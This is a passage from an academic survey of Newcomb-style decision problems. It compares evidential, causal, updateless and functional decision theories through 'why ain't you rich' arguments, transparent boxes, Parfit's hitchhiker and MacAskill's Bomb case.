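Eva would do as well as Casey if she could bind herself in advance to keep the $2,000 and then take the box for free. Wells imagines a version in which players write down their decisions and watch from a soundproof glass cell while someone else carries them out. In that version, EDT recommends the same decisions as CDT. But in the original version, Eva can't choose this plan because she doesn't believe she would carry it out.

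One could argue that this shows only how useful it is to be able to bind oneself. Wells discusses a principle that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for people who can't bind themselves. He makes two replies. First, Casey can't bind herself either, so that inability can't explain why only Eva loses money. Second, people who can bind themselves have more options and so face a different problem, and getting that problem right doesn't excuse a theory for getting this one wrong. Wells would accept the excuse if every theory gave the same bad result for people who can't bind themselves, but CDT doesn't.

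These replies are convincing if the question is whether EDT gives bad advice in the original version. Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, argues that Wells's claim isn't true of any single problem. He derives four decision problems from the example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. As Weatherson summarizes the main objection, Eva and Casey aren't in equivalent situations when they decide about the fee, because Eva expects to follow EDT later and Casey expects to follow CDT, so they have different evidence about what will happen. Casey would also pay the fee if she expected to become a follower of EDT before the second choice.

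Weatherson answers that one-boxers and two-boxers also have different expectations. In Newcomb's problem, Casey thinks her opaque box is probably empty, and Eva thinks hers is probably full. If such differences make a comparison unfair, then the WAR argument is unfair in the case people invented it for. Ahmed could reply that Eva and Casey at least start Newcomb's problem with the same information about the set-up. But Eva's forecast in Newcomb Coin Toss is gloomy because of what EDT will recommend to her, and it seems strange to excuse a theory from the results of its own predictable recommendations.

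### A game that can favour either side

Weatherson also offers a game designed to avoid Ahmed's objection. A fair coin lands, and Chooser sees the result but a second player, Demon, doesn't. Chooser says "Up" or "Down", and Demon then guesses how the coin landed. Demon wants to guess correctly. Before the game, Demon has predicted, with almost perfect reliability, what Chooser would say after heads and what Chooser would say after tails. Chooser's payoffs, in units of value, are:

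| Coin | Chooser says | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone should say Up, and Demon knows this. After tails, the payoff depends on what Demon predicted. If Demon predicted Up after tails as well, hearing Up gives it no information and hearing Down surprises it, so it guesses at random in both cases. Up then averages 34 and Down averages 22. If Demon predicted Down after tails, saying Up makes it guess heads, which pays 40, and saying Down makes it guess tails, which pays 44.

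| After tails | Demon predicted Up | Demon predicted Down |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser says Up | 34 | 40 |
| Chooser says Down | 22 | 44 |

A follower of EDT expects Demon's prediction to be right, so she compares 34 with 44 and says Down. This always reveals how the coin landed. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

Weatherson compares her with a follower of Gallow's version of CDT, which judges acts by the wealth they create. When Demon is right, saying Up gains 34 − 22 = 12 over the alternative and saying Down gains only 44 − 40 = 4. Gallow's theory therefore recommends Up. Someone who always says Up gives Demon no information, so the four payoffs for Up are equally likely and average

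(40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

The two players disagree only about what to say after tails. Weatherson argues that they have the same relevant beliefs at that point, because both would have said Up after heads and both know that Demon knew it. So Ahmed's objection to Wells doesn't apply. The result doesn't hold for every causal theory, though, because some versions of CDT agree with EDT in this game and others permit either answer.

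Weatherson doesn't conclude that EDT is false. He replaces the 400 with some other positive number, *x*. A follower of Gallow's theory then averages (108 + *x*)/4, while a follower of EDT still averages 42. If *x* is below 60, the follower of EDT averages more. With *x* = 20, for example, she averages 42 and the follower of Gallow's theory averages 32.

But changing *x* doesn't change either theory's advice, because *x* matters only after heads, when both recommend Up anyway. Once the coin has landed tails, you can no longer get *x*, and both theories evaluate your options only by what can still happen. WAR arguments instead depend on which theory you would have been best off adopting before the coin landed. Weatherson thinks it makes no sense to choose between these theories by a payoff that neither takes into account where they disagree. This seems right, and it is a problem for followers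 of EDT who rely on WAR arguments. Weatherson leaves open whether defenders of theories that evaluate a choice as part of an earlier plan can use such arguments.

### Paying for more bad news

Lewis accused EDT of recommending an irrational policy of managing the news. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree, but they don't think Newcomb's problem proves it, because some theories recommend one-boxing for other reasons. They offer a case in which the only predictor is the chooser himself.

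John's captors toss a fair coin. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First they put him through two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes, and 90% of the time its colour matches the coin, with green for heads and red for tails. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that it flashes red in any later round. After each round, his captors erase his memory of it. John sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is, but he is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. Should he pay?

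John obviously shouldn't pay the dollar, because the coin has already landed. But EDT recommends paying, as long as he cares enough about torture and little enough about a dollar. If he is someone who doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second round, and the light may be red only because he rigged it. The red light is then weaker evidence of tails, so paying is good news.

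This reasoning depends on a disputed question about how to treat evidence when you don't know what time it is. On one minority view, paying makes no difference to John's credence. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by making one of the two lights bright and the other dim, with a second fair coin deciding the order, so that John never has the same experience twice. Suppose he sees a dim red light. If he is a payer and the first coin landed tails, the light in the first round is red with probability 0.9 and the light in the second with probability 0.99, an average of 0.945. If it landed heads, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.19, an average of 0.145. His credence that he faces torture is therefore

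0.945 / (0.945 + 0.145) ≈ 0.867,

compared with 0.9 if he doesn't pay.

Conitzer had already argued, in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015), that followers of EDT will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, in a puzzle where someone wakes several times without remembering earlier awakenings. John's case is simpler and avoids some of the replies to Wells. Eva pays her fee to stop herself from making a bad choice later, whereas John's dollar doesn't prevent a bad choice or change anything else he cares about.

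Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to a migraine sufferer whom a biotech company warns the day before each attack. She could pay the company for extra false alarms, which would make each warning less alarming, but she would have just as many migraines. EDT wouldn't recommend buying the false alarms in advance. But by EDT's standards, learning that she had bought them in the past would be good news, and John's payment now is evidence that he also paid in an earlier round.

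They then turn the WAR argument on EDT. Captors torture payers exactly as often as non-payers, and payers end up a dollar or two poorer, as everyone can foresee. A follower of EDT could object that we should compare people with the same information, here people looking at a red light. Torture follows a smaller share of payers' red lights than of non-payers', but that is because payers see more red lights and each John faces torture at most once.

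## How do updateless and functional decision theory use the argument?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) evaluate each choice, roughly speaking, as part of an earlier plan, so Weatherson's criticism doesn't settle whether WAR arguments can support them. Both recommend one-boxing, and their defenders argue for them largely by pointing to how much their followers win, even in cases where followers of EDT would rather not make that argument.

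### "Rational agents should win"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, explained the motive in his essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008). His first principle is that "rational agents should win", where winning means getting whatever you care about, including other people's happiness. He thinks philosophers work in the wrong order when they decide what is reasonable and then ask whether reasonable people get rich. He would start with the people who leave with the most money, develop a theory of which agents tend to do so, and use that theory to work out what is reasonable.

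Yudkowsky considers Gibbard and Harper's excuse that the predictor rewards irrationality. He agrees that some powerful being could do that. It could pay people who choose an option because its English description comes last alphabetically, and pay nothing to people who choose the same option for another reason. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem pays everyone it expects to one-box, however they reach that decision.

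Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, imagine a predictor that rewards followers of "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Their riches wouldn't show that the theory is right, because we already know that it gives bad advice nearly everywhere else. A causal theorist could similarly dismiss EDT's success in Newcomb's problem by pointing to its bad advice about the smoking lesion. But this reply begs the question against a new theory with no record of bad advice elsewhere, because the dispute is about whether one-boxing is irrational.

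This is a good answer to the complaint that the predictor discriminates against a way of thinking. It doesn't answer the opportunity defence, because a two-boxer in front of an empty box can agree that the predictor responded only to the act it expected.

Yudkowsky also replies to Joyce's Rachel, who wishes she were more like Irene. He thinks a rational person may envy someone's genes but never someone's mere choice, since she could make that choice herself. Rachel's earlier answer still applies, because she envies Irene's boxes and not her choice. Yudkowsky needs some reason to treat the prediction and the choice as a single thing, and updateless and functional decision theory try to supply one.

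### How the two theories choose

The cryptographer Wei Dai proposed UDT in posts on the forum LessWrong, beginning with *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai asks readers to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, with access to its own source code and to an input that contains all its memories and sensory data. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the procedure. Before it looks at any input, the algorithm considers every policy *f* and calculates

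EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) · U(E),

where E ranges over the ways things might go, M(*f*, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm follows *f*, and U(E) is the value of E. It finds the policy with the highest total, and when an input arrives it does what that policy says for that input. An observation tells the algorithm which part of the plan to carry out, but it never leads the algorithm to reconsider the plan.

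FDT treats a decision procedure as a mathematical function, like addition on a calculator. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048, don't affect each other, but it would be odd to suppose that one might show a different answer while the other still showed 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function. A good predictor has a model of your decision procedure, so FDT evaluates each option by what would happen if your procedure chose it wherever someone runs the procedure or accurately predicts it. With a 99% reliable predictor, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

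A lesion doesn't model anyone's decisions, so FDT holds it fixed and recommends smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore claim the one-boxer's winnings without the non-smoker's sacrifice. They also use winnings against EDT. In one case, there is a rumour that you have termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A perfect and honest predictor learns whether the rumour is true, and sends you a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if one of these holds:

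- You have no termites and will pay when you get the letter.
- You have termites and won't pay when you get the letter.

Once you have the letter, paying would be evidence that your house has no termites, so EDT recommends it. But people who would pay have termites just as often as people who wouldn't, and they lose $1,000 whenever they don't have termites. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing.

Levinstein and Soares defend FDT in a philosophy journal in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). The theory still has a large gap because it lacks a satisfactory account of how to reason from impossible suppositions. For example, if your procedure in fact recommends one-boxing, supposing that it recommends two-boxing is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no such account, although they think people manage this reasoning well enough in practice.

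Interest in AI explains some of the appeal of both theories. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that a program with access to its own code can easily commit itself in advance. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* adds that an AI whose later choices conflict with its earlier plans has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) notes that other agents can copy or inspect an AI's code, so AI systems may often meet copies and predictors of themselves, which people rarely do.

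### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Now suppose that both boxes are transparent. The predictor put $1 million in one if and only if it predicted that, on seeing the million, you would leave the $1,000 in the other. You see the million. Should you take the $1,000 as well?

CDT and EDT both say yes. You can see that taking both gives you $1,001,000 and taking one gives you $1,000,000. Your choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box, because you already know. But the predictor can foresee this reasoning, so followers of both theories usually find the million missing. With a 99% reliable predictor, the possible policies have these averages:

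| If you see the million | If the box is empty | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

For the policy in the top row, the predictor is right 99% of the time and you get $1,000,000. Otherwise you find the box empty and take the $1,000, so the average is

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

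If you always take both, you usually get $1,000, but 1% of the time you get everything:

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

Gibbard and Harper used a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes to argue against one-boxers. If getting richer showed that a choice was rational, EDT would be wrong in this case, and the right theory would tell people to leave behind $1,000 for no apparent reason. Arntzenius uses the case similarly. Ahmed can reply with his test of foreseeability, because someone looking at an empty box can't foresee getting a million dollars from it, whatever they do.

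Defenders of FDT accept the conclusion that Gibbard and Harper thought absurd, that you should leave the $1,000 even when you can see the million. FDT evaluates the answer your decision procedure gives when you see the million. If that answer were "take both", the predictor would probably have foreseen it and you would be looking at an empty box. So FDT treats the million as still at stake. MacDermott and colleagues show that FDT gives this verdict because it doesn't update on observations, not because of its special notion of dependence. An agent who followed CDT without updating would also leave the $1,000.

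Yudkowsky and Soares try to make the verdict more attractive by comparing it with a case from Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who is very good at detecting lies will take you to the city only if you are going to pay her $1,000 once you get there. Once in the city, you would have nothing to gain by paying, so CDT and EDT would both recommend keeping the money. The driver can tell that you would keep it, so she leaves you to die. Many people think the rational traveller pays, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the transparent-box problem has the same structure.

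But they also mention that the traveller would be betraying someone who saved her life, and this difference might explain our intuitions. Someone who cares about that has a reason to pay under any of these theories. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) makes the same kind of point about blackmail. A follower of CDT who is proud enough to prefer ruin to paying will refuse, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. So we can often get the benefits that FDT promises by keeping CDT and changing what people care about.

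### Before and after the prediction

Everyone agrees that the best policy to adopt before the prediction is one-boxing. Even CDT recommends committing to it then, because the commitment helps cause the million to be there. The disagreement is about which act to choose once the predictor has finished. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it must also be rational to act predictably as if you had committed to it. FDT's followers would then get the benefits of commitment without its drawbacks.

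A causal theorist can resist this step. Committing before the prediction costs $1,000 and helps to produce a million, whereas leaving the $1,000 after the prediction produces nothing. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) suggests using CDT to evaluate characters as well as acts. We could then say that the traveller should become someone who pays the driver, but that keeping the money is still the right act once she reaches the city.

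A program following CDT would still take both boxes against some predictors even if it could freely rewrite its own code. Suppose it gets the chance on Tuesday. A predictor who studies its code on Wednesday will see the new version, so CDT recommends writing code that one-boxes against her. But a predictor who studied the code on Monday has already filled the box or left it empty, and new code can't change that. CDT therefore recommends writing code that still takes both boxes against Monday's predictor, and the program will probably get only $1,000 from that game.

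Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, makes a similar point using a prediction made before the agent's birth. He considers a principle, later discussed by Wells, that excuses bad results that arise only without binding. Under this principle, the transparent-box case is no objection to EDT. A follower of EDT who can bind herself will commit to one box before she looks, because the commitment is good news about what she will see. A follower of CDT has no reason to do the same if the predictor acted before she was born. So the principle would remove the matching argument against EDT but not the WAR argument against CDT.

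Meacham rejects the principle, partly because some theories avoid the bad results without any binding. One is "committal" decision theory, which recommends whatever you would have wanted to bind yourself to, given your initial credences and values. This theory is close to UDT, and Meacham admits that it also has odd results. For example, it implies that an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar should go there and not drink, even if she expects to drink.

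Yudkowsky and Soares think the correct theory should recommend its own use, and CDT fails to do so when it recommends writing different code. Joyce and some other causal theorists accept this result. The result seems less damaging because any theory could recommend its own replacement in the wrong environment. MacAskill imagines a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake, and he would want his child to follow a different theory there.

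### Imposing a theory on a population

Even when the choice is between policies, one-boxing isn't always better. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, imagines an official who can impose a decision theory on a whole population, perhaps through education, and wants to make people as well off as possible on average. If imposing CDT instead of EDT would raise the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing by Δ, then CDT gains each person the sure $1,000 but costs them an average of Δ × $1,000,000. So EDT does better only if Δ is greater than 0.001.

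That threshold is low, but even a reliable predictor might not meet it. If she uses people's neural activity, a change of theory may change what she predicts. If she uses only age, sex and education, she might predict people's current choices well, but her predictions wouldn't change when the official taught them a new theory. Then Δ is zero, and imposing CDT makes everyone $1,000 richer.

One of MacAskill's objections to FDT involves a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. She isn't running or modelling anyone's decision procedure, so FDT seems to recommend two-boxing, although one-boxers are still richer on average. MacAskill thinks FDT then loses much of its motivation, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

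FDT's defenders can use Sjölander's measure to answer this. Teaching Scots to take both boxes wouldn't make this predictor leave theirs empty, so two-boxing is the better policy against her. But anyone who gives this answer has to argue for one-boxing by showing that adopting the policy would make people richer, not just that one-boxers are richer. A causal theorist can agree that it would when Δ is large, and still take both boxes when the official arrives too late to affect the prediction.

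### Which situations should we compare?

FDT's good record with transparent boxes also depends on averaging over people who see different things, which treats someone who sees a million and someone who sees an empty box as facing the same problem. Schwarz thinks they face different problems, for the same reason that his dinner guests did. Among people who see the million, those who take both boxes get $1,001,000 and followers of FDT get $1,000,000.

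One could object that followers of CDT rarely get the million. Schwarz replies that a theory of choice should do well across many decision problems "no matter how these problems came about". He admits that he can't prove this is the right test.

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their test to "fair" problems, where your beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on your behaviour in the problem at hand. They say they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem where FDT loses to a rival, but admit they can't yet define fairness. For example, suppose Fiona follows FDT, and we punish anyone who does what a copy of her would do. Fiona always loses and others may not, even though the rule mentions only acts. Causal theorists would add that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, since the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box.

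Schwarz describes a case where FDT seems to make its followers worse off. You are deciding whether to have a child, knowing that having one would make you miserable. You have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, you probably wouldn't exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having the child, and its followers lead much worse lives than followers of CDT. A commenter on Schwarz's post replies that FDT still comes out ahead because it makes you less likely never to have existed. The commenter is counting possible people who were never born among the losers, while Schwarz compares the lives of people who actually face the choice.

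### The Bomb case

MacAskill's best-known objection also concerns someone who already knows what the predictor did. In his example, you must take one of two open boxes, Left and Right. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which you would choose, and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted Right. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, and you can see the bomb. You are the last person in the universe, so no one will learn what you chose or predict your choices again.

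CDT and EDT recommend paying $100 to take Right, because Left contains the bomb. MacAskill says that FDT recommends Left, because if your decision procedure chose Left, the predictor's simulation of you would almost certainly have chosen it too, and there would be no bomb. Choosing Left does save money as a policy, since people who would choose Right always pay $100, while people who would choose Left pay nothing and burn only if the predictor makes her one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake. Left therefore has the better average outcome unless you would pay more than 100 trillion trillion dollars to avoid burning. But in this case you already know that you would burn if you took Left. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must tell people to choose the best option when they are certain of every option's outcome, and FDT doesn't.

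Another commenter on the critique points out that the story doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, it would have taken Left. The bomb in front of you then shows that the predictor made a mistake, and UDT recommends Right. If the simulation did see a bomb, you can't be sure that you aren't the simulation. A selfish person might still choose Right, reasoning that only a real person has anything to lose. UDT rules this out because it doesn't let you care more about yourself than about your copies. On this view, the case may be a problem for applying UDT to selfish people.

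Abram Demski, a defender of UDT, replies more directly in a comment on the critique. He says that UDT does best by the probabilities you had before observing anything, and that the predictor's error rate, which is given in the story, provides those probabilities. He argues that anyone who describes a decision problem should be able to say how people come to face it, and that we should judge a policy by how it does over that whole process.

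MacAskill objects that earlier probabilities are a poor guide. If you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches and have since learned that you prefer hummus, you should choose hummus. Demski answers that UDT agrees, because the best policy from the start was to choose whichever you turned out to prefer. This answers the sandwich example, where the earlier plan and the new information lead to the same choice, but in the Bomb case they conflict. MacAskill can accept that taking Left is part of a policy that nearly always saves $100, just as a two-boxer can accept that one-boxing is the better policy, and still deny that this gives someone who sees the bomb any reason to take Left.
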